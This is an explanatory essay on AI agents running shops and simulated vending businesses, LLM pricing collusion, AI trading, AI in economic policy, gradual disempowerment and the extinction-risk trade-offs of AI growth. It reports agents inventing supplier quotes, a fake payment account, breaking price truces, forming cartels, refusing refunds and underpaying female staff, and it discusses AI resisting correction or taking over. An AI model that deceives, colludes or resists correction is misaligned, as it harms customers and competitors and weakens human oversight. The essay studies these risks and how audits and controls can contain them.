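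Andon Labs has since put an agent in charge of people. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but made scheduling mistakes. According to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026), Luna also paid female employees less, which an owner could not have seen from sales figures alone.

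### Businesses that AI runs

When Claudius started in 2025, it had no manager. It chose what to sell, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. It lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It gave discounts to people who asked and sold metal cubes at a loss. After someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it resumed them within days.

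In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before replying to a request, which Anthropic counts among its most effective changes. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but weekly losses became rare. A separate agent that only made branded merchandise also did well, partly because it had a clear role.

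People still stocked the shelves, approved every purchase and stepped in when the agents made mistakes. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage, and it announced that a member of staff was the new chief executive after accepting an unsupported claim about a vote.

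The amounts of money in such experiments are small. By August 2025, seven machines had made just over $14,000 in total sales, not profits, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Luna's owners gave it a larger budget of $100,000, along with a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive, since it decides what to sell and at what price. The shop had made no profit by late April, which is normal for a new business. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely.

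Agents earn more in simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may act against the agent's interests, and the score is the average of five runs. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. By July 2026, according to TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182.

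Another version, the Arena, lets several agents compete at the same location and send each other emails, goods and money. The table combines the balances TechFeed reports for a July round with the number of broken price truces that TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives.

| Model | Final balance | Truces broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
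| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 invented quotes from other suppliers to get a better price. It wrote that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. It paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs.

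Such conduct varies by model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 colluded less than earlier models but also earned less.

Dishonesty isn't always more profitable, however. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while its rival lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman has an interest in the comparison, but he was citing Andon's results.

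These simulations may overstate the danger, because only the final balance counts and nobody suffers if an agent cheats. A model may also behave differently if it believes the situation is real, as in the blackmail tests. But many firms also reward managers mainly for profit. A board that judged the Arena agents only by their balances would have no reason to prefer Kimi K3's record to Opus 5's.

### Limits and ways back

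Spending limits were useful in Project Vend. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so a person checked each purchase before the shop paid for it. But most of the shop's losses came from low prices, discounts and refunds, which a limit on purchases doesn't cover. A firm would have to limit the revenue an agent can give away as well as the money it can spend.

A contract can also create a debt that doesn't appear as spending. The onion contract covered 400 pounds at $0.65, or $260, and the shop would have had to pay the difference if the price rose. At $2 a pound, it would have owed $540 (400 × 1.35), more than twice the contract's original value. Even a spending limit that counted this possible debt would not have made the contract legal. Limits on an agent's authority to sign contracts, hire people or negotiate with competitors would have addressed the problem more directly.

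Whether a firm can reverse a decision often depends on how long it waits. Sumner accepted the Rust code before he was confident enough to release it as the standard version, and users could try it early and report faults. The last Zig version remained available, but each month of new work in Rust makes it harder to return to Zig. A firm could set a deadline for deciding whether to keep a change, and maintain the old system until then.

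Other decisions are hard to reverse from the start. Andon Labs can switch Luna off, but that won't end the three-year lease or recover the money spent on candles. Firing an employee doesn't undo the hiring, and lowering prices doesn't undo an illegal agreement to fix them. An agent could recommend such decisions and leave a person to approve them. This would slow a shop very little, because it rarely signs a lease or hires anyone.

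### Audits and capable staff

An auditor has to look at more than the results the agent was trying to improve. Profit figures wouldn't reveal invented quotes or a cartel, but the agents' emails would. In the onion case, the useful check came from a person who knew something neither agent had considered. A firm could give such a person access to the full record and make sure her pay doesn't depend on the agent's results.

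Reading everything would cost too much, so an auditor might examine a random 5 per cent of an agent's negotiations. If the agent lies in 20 negotiations over a year, the auditor has a 64 per cent chance of examining at least one of them (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 50 lies, the chance is 92 per cent. But the audit would miss a single illegal contract 95 per cent of the time. Random audits are therefore good for finding repeated misconduct, but firms still need to check every rare and serious decision.

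The firm also needs staff who could do the work if it switched the agent off. Sumner had the agents translate Bun into Rust almost line by line so that engineers who knew the old code could still follow the new version, although a less literal translation might have been more elegant. Engineers at the company that He and colleagues studied may gradually lose the ability to follow their code. By the end, AI wrote about 90 per cent of pull requests, and people commented on only a fifth. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* recommends checking directly how well people understand such work.

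A simple test would be to switch the agents off for a day and see whether the staff can repair a fault, pay suppliers or set prices. Doing this every three months would take up about 1.6 per cent of the working year. The first attempts would probably go badly and disrupt more work than this, but a firm loses less by learning from a planned day than from a real failure. A shop as small as the one in Anthropic's office hardly needs the test, because anyone could take over running it.

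### Directors who stay responsible

A firm generally can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Individual directors are harder to hold responsible. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, every director must be a human being, so an AI can't sit on a board even if it runs the company in practice. Directors there may be personally liable if, in bad faith, they fail to set up any system for monitoring the company or ignore that system's warnings, but courts rarely find this. A board that receives a monthly report on its agents would probably meet this standard even if the report omitted the emails.

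Holding directors responsible gives them a reason to pay for checks, but not the time or knowledge to carry them out. In the study by He and colleagues, a human approved about half of the pull requests without commenting. Some of those reviewers surely read the code carefully, but the record can't show which ones. If a firm makes a person responsible for every AI decision but gives her only a few seconds for each, the arrangement mainly determines who gets blamed. She needs enough time to examine the important decisions, and the authority to stop the agent without permission from the manager whose targets it serves.

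### Whether rivals who delegate more will win

Firms that refuse to delegate individual tasks to AI will probably fall behind. Even the cautious estimate of 1.46 times as many pull requests is a large gain for a software company, and Sumner says he would never have attempted the Bun translation without AI. But Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that a firm gains little from further delegation once human work becomes the bottleneck. At that point, a rival with half as many agents but more skilled reviewers could release more software.

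Much less evidence supports handing over strategy. Neither Project Vend nor Andon Market compared the agent with a human manager running the same shop. Barak and Edelman expected a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers to compete well with one run by an AI, and results from the shops so far give no reason to reject this. Claudius also made more profit under tighter control, when it had to follow procedures that slowed it down.

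This could change as models improve, and competition can reward delegation even when it does worse on average. Suppose 100 cautious firms grow by 5 per cent a year and never fail, while 100 bold firms delegate more and grow by 10 per cent, but each has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing every year. After ten years, about 60 bold firms remain, each 2.6 times its original size, compared with 1.6 times for a cautious firm. But the bold firms together are worth about 155 times the original value of one firm, and the cautious ones about 163 times. Investors would have done better with the cautious group, but managers who looked at the largest companies in the industry would see firms that had delegated more.

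## Can markets and governments rely on AI and still steer the economy?

The owner of an AI-run shop can read the agent's emails or switch it off. Nobody can do this with a market, even if each firm has its own AI under control, because prices result from the decisions of many firms. Governments influence markets through laws, taxes and interest rates, and they have begun to use AI for some of this work.

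### High prices without an agreement

Andon Labs' simulated agents proposed their price-fixing deals by email, but learning systems can also reach high prices without contacting each other. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studied this in a simulated market where two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. The figures below follow from the paper's demand formula.

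| Prices | Profit per period |
|---|---|
| Both firms charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22 each |
| Both charge 1.93, the price a monopolist would choose | 34 each |
| One charges 1.93 and the other undercuts it at 1.66 | 20 and 41 |

A firm that undercuts its rival gains about 7 in that period. If the rival then cuts its own price and both end up at 1.47, each earns about 11 less per period than before, so one period of the price war more than cancels the gain. A firm that expects this response will keep its price high without any promise from its rival. At the high price, customers pay 31 per cent more than under competition and buy about 23 per cent less.

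Simple pricing programs can learn by trial and error not to undercut each other. In Q-learning, a program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation, such as "both firms charged a high price last time". After each period, it moves the score for the price it chose a little towards the profit it earned plus the value of the situation that followed. Undercutting brings a good profit at first but may lead to a price war, so the score for a lower price can fall below the score for a high one. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learning programs could settle on prices above the competitive level. But the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them, which gave firms reasons not to use them.

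Language models need no such training. Fish and colleagues gave each firm its own pricing agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and told it in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit. In each of 300 periods, the agent received recent prices, its own sales and its own earlier notes, then set a new price. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them to avoid price wars or that the competitor was a computer.

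The agents set prices in 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that profit came first, while the other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets, but they were much higher with the first. Profits in those runs were close to a monopolist's, and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. The mention of lower prices doesn't explain the difference, because the agents already had that information.

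One cause of the high prices may be the agents' worry about price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test this, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The high prices also persisted when the firms used different algorithms, when demand was noisy or favoured one firm, and when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4.

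The experiment leaves out much of what keeps real prices down, such as new competitors and customers who learn to shop around. But better models may still keep prices high. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which managers with strong cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while weaker ones undercut their competitors and earned less. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools. Firms that adopted AI pricing have also raised their markups faster than others, though other differences between the firms may explain this.

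Language models can weaken competition in other ways. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments in which firms run by language models divided up product markets without messaging each other. It also reviews research in which online platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, at the customers' expense.

Competition law is the natural safeguard, but it mostly depends on evidence of communication or shared intent. Banning high prices in themselves would also punish a firm with a popular product. Regulators can't easily police the instructions given to pricing agents, since harmless-looking phrases changed prices so much. They could require a firm to test its pricing agent in a simulated market before using it, and to record how the agent responds when a competitor cuts its price. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in 2026 that a company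 has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

### AI traders

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found a similar effect among simulated traders, who earn the most as a group if they limit how much they trade on what they know.

Suppose an asset trades at 100, two traders know it is worth 110, and each unit they buy raises the price by 0.01. If they compete, each buys 333 units, the price rises to about 106.7 and each earns about 1,110. If each buys only 250, the price stops at 105 and each earns 1,250. Either could then earn 1,406 by buying 375 while the other still bought 250. When both buy only 250, the price also ends 5 below the true value instead of 3.3, so other people can learn less from it about what the asset is worth.

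In the main experiments, two Q-learning traders knew each asset's true value. They traded alongside people who bought and sold at random, investors who ignored news, and a market maker who set the price. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 separate sessions, and each session ran until neither trader had changed its strategy for a million periods. On average, the AI traders earned more than they would have by competing but less than they would have as a perfect cartel. Dou and colleagues found two reasons for this.

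In a quiet market, traders can tell from the price whether somebody has traded heavily. The programs learned to trade cautiously after a small price movement and aggressively after a large one. If one program broke this pattern by trading heavily, the aggressive trading in the following periods hurt it, as in a price war.

In a noisy market, the price carries too little information for this, but the programs became cautious by mistake. Suppose that a large order earns 10 on average and a small one earns 8. If the first large orders happen to lose 20, the program gives them a low score and stops trying them, so the score is never corrected. If they happen to earn 40, it keeps trying them until the score falls back towards 10. The program therefore corrects only the errors that make large orders look too good. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

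In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Dou and Goldstein explain that in quiet markets the profits from collusion come mainly from investors who ignore news, such as small investors who bet that recent price movements will reverse. In very noisy markets, the profits come from people who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues say the programs never had. He has a point about blame, since a trader who places small orders because large ones lost money has done nothing that a court would normally punish. But other investors get worse prices with or without an agreement, so regulators may have to change the conditions that make such behaviour profitable. Having more competing traders reduces this behaviour in the simulations,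 while concentrated AI technology, a monopoly on data and similar algorithms increase it.

It is less clear how often this happens in real markets. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. With one trade per second during American trading hours, the lower figure would take more than three years and the higher one about 8,500. Real markets would change long before then. Trading firms do train programs in simulated markets, where they can practice this much, but what they learn there may not work against real competitors.

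### The crash of 6 May 2010

Fast trading systems can also cause harm within minutes. On 6 May 2010, at 2.32 p.m. New York time, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. According to a report by the American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, the program aimed to sell futures equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

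Trading volume was a poor measure of the number of willing buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth. If such trading doubles the volume, a program that sells in proportion to volume doubles its sales, even with no new buyers. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in less than five minutes.

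At 2.45 p.m., the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling for a while, and some sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

As far as anyone knows, the selling program did what its operator had told it to do. The five-second pause was too short for anyone to analyse the problem, but it interrupted the feedback between the programs and gave buyers a chance to return. American regulators have since added halts for individual shares and longer ones for the whole market after falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent. The market-wide halts stopped trading four times in March 2020.

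Trading halts suit markets because most investors, unlike the crew of a ship under missile attack, lose little by waiting a few minutes. But on 24 August 2015, almost 1,300 halts in individual securities made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares. Halts also do nothing about collusion, since a price that stays too high never triggers one.

Financial authorities worry that AI will make sudden crises more likely. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to bring them about, and that many firms using similar models might misjudge the same risk. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. The Board was particularly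 concerned about firms' dependence on a few suppliers. A trading halt is little help if dozens of banks restart the same faulty model afterwards, so regulators would also need to know which firms rely on which supplier.

### Forecasts and policy targets

Governments and central banks can use AI to predict the economy. Economists at the European Central Bank have used machine learning to forecast inflation about as well as standard models and surveys of experts. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis had a Google language model forecast American inflation for 2019 to 2023. Its errors were mostly smaller than those of professional forecasters.

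But the model had learned from text written during those years, so it may have remembered some of the answers. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu showed in 2025 that language models can recall exact past values of economic data, and that telling them to ignore this knowledge doesn't reliably work. A fair test needs forecasts recorded before the outcome, and collecting them takes years for a variable such as annual inflation.

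In *The AI Economist* (2022), Zheng, Trott and colleagues had an AI system set taxes in a simulated economy while the simulated workers learned how to respond. They trained it to maximise the product of total output and equality. On that measure, it scored 16 per cent better than a well-known tax formula, even though some workers learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes.

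This target is also a proxy objective. Suppose one policy gives an output of 100 and an equality score of 0.5, and another gives 70 and 0.8. The products are 50 and 56, so the system selects the second policy, even though its output is 30 per cent lower. A voter could reasonably choose either, and might also care about health or free time, which the target leaves out.

A central bank has the same difficulty. Suppose it must choose between inflation of 3 per cent with unemployment of 5 per cent, and inflation of 2 per cent with unemployment of 8 per cent. An AI told only to keep inflation at 2 per cent picks the second. Suppose the AI is instead told to minimise the squared distance of inflation from 2 per cent plus *w* times the squared distance of unemployment from 5 per cent. The first option then scores 1 and the second scores 9*w*, so the AI picks the first if *w* exceeds 1/9. The bank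 can use better forecasts to predict how each option will affect jobs and prices, but not to determine how many jobs are worth losing to lower inflation by a percentage point.

To avoid choosing a target themselves, Koster and colleagues at DeepMind trained an AI in 2022 to find rules for sharing money that players in an investment game would vote for. Its rule won a majority against several alternatives. This brings people's preferences into the design, but a majority can still neglect a minority, and players in a short game can't judge what a rule would do to an economy over ten years.

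In most economic policy, little is lost by limiting what AI can decide on its own. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank normally set interest rates eight times a year, so an AI that could decide in seconds would gain almost nothing by acting without approval. It could prepare forecasts and options while elected or appointed officials chose the targets and explained their decisions in public. Requiring human approval is harder during a bank run, because depositors can now withdraw their money within hours, but officials can approve the emergency rules in advance.

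### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose their influence over the economy even if each of these systems obeyed its operator. Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for this in 2025. Their argument has roughly five premises.

1. States and firms serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a firm needs workers and customers.
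2. AI may become able to replace people in most of these roles at a lower cost.
3. Competition pushes each organisation to make the change, even if its leaders would prefer to wait.
4. Organisations that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to insist.
5. Losses in one area spread to others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and these in turn shape the economy.

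Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people might lose their influence permanently. They think this could plausibly end in human extinction, because people need a considerable share of the world's resources to live well.

Taxes show how the fourth premise might work. Suppose a government collects 80% of its revenue from workers and 20% from five AI companies. If a tenth of the workers strike and pay no tax, it loses 8% of its revenue. If an average company leaves, it loses 4%. After automation, it collects 10% from workers and 90% from the companies. It would then lose 1% from the same strike and 18% from the company's departure, so a finance minister would listen much more carefully to the companies.

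Oil-rich countries offer some evidence, since their governments also depend less on taxing workers. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little political power. Norway has remained a democracy, though it already had strong institutions when it found oil. So dependence on people's taxes probably helps keep governments responsive, but it isn't the only thing that does. The comparison may be too reassuring, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order.

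The second premise goes well beyond what AI can do today. Software firms, which have delegated more to AI than most, still depend on people to decide what to build and to review the code. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A shortage of chips, an economic crisis or public anger about lost jobs could interrupt it. That would give people time to respond, but they might not use it.

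### Measuring who decides

If people lose influence in many small steps, they won't notice the loss unless someone measures it. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring it with social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. They examine "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a question if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member to remain decisive. They measure how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

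In a committee of nine that decides by majority, any five members form a minimal coalition, so there are 126 such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| AI members | Minimal coalitions with only people | Minimal coalitions with only AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 0 |
| 1 | 56 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 126 |

The first AI member removes more than half of the all-human coalitions. With four AI members, people still hold most of the seats, but they can decide by themselves only if all five agree, so counting seats would understate how much control they have lost. But the table treats every AI member as an independent voter. If each one voted as a group of citizens instructed, people would have lost much less control.

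Moon and Boudreaux call this process AI enfranchisement. People can also lose influence through disenfranchisement, when an organisation removes them from decisions. If it cut the committee from nine people to three, a majority of two could decide everything.

The hardest process to notice is agenda control, in which AI has no vote but determines what people vote on. Suppose three ministers must choose between plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. An AI that schedules the votes can therefore choose the winner, even though the ministers vote freely and every coalition consists of people. If they vote on B against C first, B wins and then loses to A, but if they vote on A against B first, A wins and then loses to C.

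Agenda control is even easier if the AI can leave options out. A minister who receives three proposals from a list of 200 doesn't know what the other 197 were. She could write down her own ideas before she reads the AI's proposals. Boudreaux says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that he does this. Her staff could also examine a random sample of the rejected options.

In the model's formal end state, one minimal coalition decides every question. A human dictator would also fit this description, but a committee of nine AI systems voting by majority would not, even though people would have no say. So who belongs to the coalitions matters more than how close a government is to the end state. Boudreaux also suggests watching simpler trends, such as how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. However, fewer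 overrides may only mean weaker checking, as with the fall in flags for OpenAI's Astra.

Boudreaux thinks the loss of control could be irreversible because people would no longer have the skills to take over, removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive, and the AI systems in charge might not give power back. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations regularly test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that governments consider a minimum level of human participation in areas such as the military and critical infrastructure.

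### Influence without labour

Critics of the disempowerment argument can point out that people already have influence that doesn't come from work. Pensioners vote, own property and receive large public benefits. A court will enforce a retired shareholder's rights against a company that has never needed her labour. If these institutions survive, people could live on the profits of automated firms and still govern themselves.

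However, the people who enforce these rights still have jobs. If officials, police and judges relied on AI for most of their decisions, a pensioner's vote would protect her only as long as those systems, and whoever directed them, upheld the election result. Laws that keep people in these roles would therefore help protect these rights as well as jobs.

If a few people hold most of the shares in AI companies, everyone else may depend on those owners' goodwill or on taxes. A government could tax the companies' profits, which would replace lost revenue from taxes on wages but might drive some companies abroad. Or it could buy shares through a public fund and pay every citizen a dividend. In a country of 50 million people, a fund that owned a fifth of the shares in companies with combined profits of $500 billion a year could pay each citizen $2,000 a year.

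Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. In 2016, the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, which shows that even a popular payment depends on politics. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people have influence partly because governments need their work and taxes, voters would find it easier to secure such a fund while that need lasts.

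## How much risk would the gains justify?

How much a public fund could pay each citizen depends on how much AI adds to the economy, and the highest estimates are several hundred times the lowest. A larger gain can justify a larger risk, but the acceptable risk rises much more slowly than wealth because an extra dollar benefits people less as they get richer.

### From almost nothing to 30 per cent a year

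In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the average cost saving. If AI makes 5 per cent of an economy's work 14 per cent cheaper, for example, the gain is 0.7 per cent. This method suits an AI that does some existing tasks more cheaply, but not one that could do nearly all of them.

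Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. They take 1.75 per cent a year as normal growth and expect 20 to 30 per cent with such an AI, because computers could then replace workers everywhere and firms can add computers much faster than a population can grow. The table shows how much the growth rate matters. The middle row is a fast-growth case that economists often use.

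| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Output grows tenfold in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75% | 40 years | 133 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 24 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 9 years |

The forecasts differ mainly because economists disagree about whether some essential work will still need people. Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that some software work does, since even unlimited AI work would raise output by only about a quarter if human work stayed the same. If AI could also do the human part, this limit would disappear. Growiec and Prettner also assume that energy and other equipment won't hold growth back, which is far from certain if the economy is growing by 30 per cent a year.

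They also count high-level decisions in business, politics and war as essential work. In their model, people who keep making these decisions slow everything else down, so explosive growth requires an AI takeover, which can include people handing over power voluntarily. If they are right, nobody can have the largest gains and keep control. But people may be able to keep control and still make large gains by setting objectives and inspecting results without approving every step, as Drexler argues they can in research on AI. That might allow growth well above 1.75 per cent, though perhaps not 30 per cent.

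### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs faster growth against the chance that AI kills everyone. He starts from what Americans pay to avoid risks to their lives, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000. That is about six times average consumption, which is about $40,000 a year.

In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction a year. Society should keep using it as long as the growth rate exceeds the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured as a multiple of annual consumption. At the start, a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. As people become richer, this multiple rises, and they should stop using AI when it reaches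 ten.

When that happens depends on utility, a measure of how good life is at a given level of consumption. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. Society would then use the AI for 40 years, and consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one in three chance that everyone died along the way. But a risk of 2 per cent a year is as bad as losing 12 per cent of consumption from the start, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. Nobody can measure the risk accurately enough to tell them apart, so a government can't use this version to decide what to do.

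A one-off choice shows more clearly how the acceptable risk depends on utility. Suppose AI either kills everyone at once or permanently multiplies everyone's consumption by ten, roughly the gain Russell imagined. Suppose also that life at today's consumption is worth 6 units of utility and death is worth 0.

- With logarithmic utility, life at ten times today's consumption is worth 6 + ln 10, or about 8.3. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28 per cent.
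- With a relative risk aversion of 2, extra consumption loses value faster. Life at *c* times today's consumption is worth 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6.9 for a tenfold increase. The limit is then 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13 per cent.

Relative risk aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when relative risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility) and a quarter as much when it is 2. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of extinction for different gains.

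| Consumption multiplied by | Logarithmic utility | Relative risk aversion of 2 | Relative risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 28% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 43% | 14.2% | 7.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

With a risk aversion of 2, life can never be worth more than 7 units, however rich people become. A doubling of consumption brings half of the possible improvement, and a tenfold increase brings nine tenths of it. The acceptable risk is therefore almost the same whether AI makes people ten times or a thousand times richer. With logarithmic utility, every further tenfold increase is worth as much as the first, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing. Growiec and Prettner note that most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1, but they warn that people's attitudes to money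 may not reveal how much risk of extinction they would accept.

The example also assumes that consumption would stay the same without AI. In a fuller version of Jones's model, it grows by 2 per cent a year anyway. With a risk aversion of 2, life without AI is then worth an average of 6.5 units instead of 6, with later years counting for less. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1 per cent, because people would eventually have got some of the gains without AI. If AI raised growth to 10 per cent a year, the limit would be 4.9 per cent.

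### Longer lives

People may hope for cures more than for money, and the prospect of longer lives sharply raises the acceptable risk. In one of Jones's cases, AI halves the death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With a risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10 per cent, the highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent.

In the model, extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does, but Jones discounts later years at an effective rate of 1 per cent a year on top of the death rate. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year then raises the value of a life from 1/0.02 = 50 years to 1/0.015, or about 67. The longer life alone justifies a risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or 25 per cent, even if nobody becomes richer.

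This holds only if people can't live longer without the dangerous AI. A narrow system like AlphaFold can help researchers develop drugs without running an economy, and an advisory AI can suggest treatments for doctors to test. If such systems could provide half of the extra years, the remaining half would justify much less additional risk.

### A limit of 0.28 per cent

Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter limit. Their preferred case assumes a risk aversion of 1.5, growth of 30 per cent a year with AI, and a discount rate of 3 per cent, so each year counts 3 per cent less than the one before. In that case, society should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 per cent. The limit rises to 45 per cent with logarithmic utility and falls to about 0.001 per cent with a risk aversion of 2.

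Much of this difference comes from the value they place on staying alive. Their formula gives life no value at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or $17 million for someone who consumes $40,000. Jones values it at six times a year's consumption. Using his figure in their otherwise unchanged calculation raises the limit from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. People's ordinary choices about safety support a figure much closer to Jones's, so 0.28 per cent is probably far below the risk that people now alive would accept for themselves.

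The paper also counts disasters that happen later. An AI might share people's goals at first but resist correction when circumstances change or people find a mistake in the goals. The paper therefore divides the risk into four chances: that such an AI arrives, that it takes over, that it is misaligned from the start, and that an initially aligned AI can't be corrected. If each is 50 per cent, the total risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 19 per cent. Cutting the chance of a takeover to 10 per cent would lower the total to about 4 per cent. Making every aligned AI fully correctable would lower it only to 12.5 per cent, because the AI might still be misaligned from the start. These are guesses, but they show why keeping people in charge can help even if researchers never learn to verify an AI's goals.

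Published guesses of the total risk vary widely. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it below 0.01 per cent, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a global ban on advanced AI, puts it above 95 per cent. Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds under unrestrained development is for takeover, which people might survive. People who agree that 13 per cent is the right limit can therefore still disagree completely about whether to go ahead.

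### The price of a lower risk

Decisions about safety spending need less agreement, because a government can justify the spending without knowing whether the total risk is acceptable. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent, and many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high as that mortality risk.

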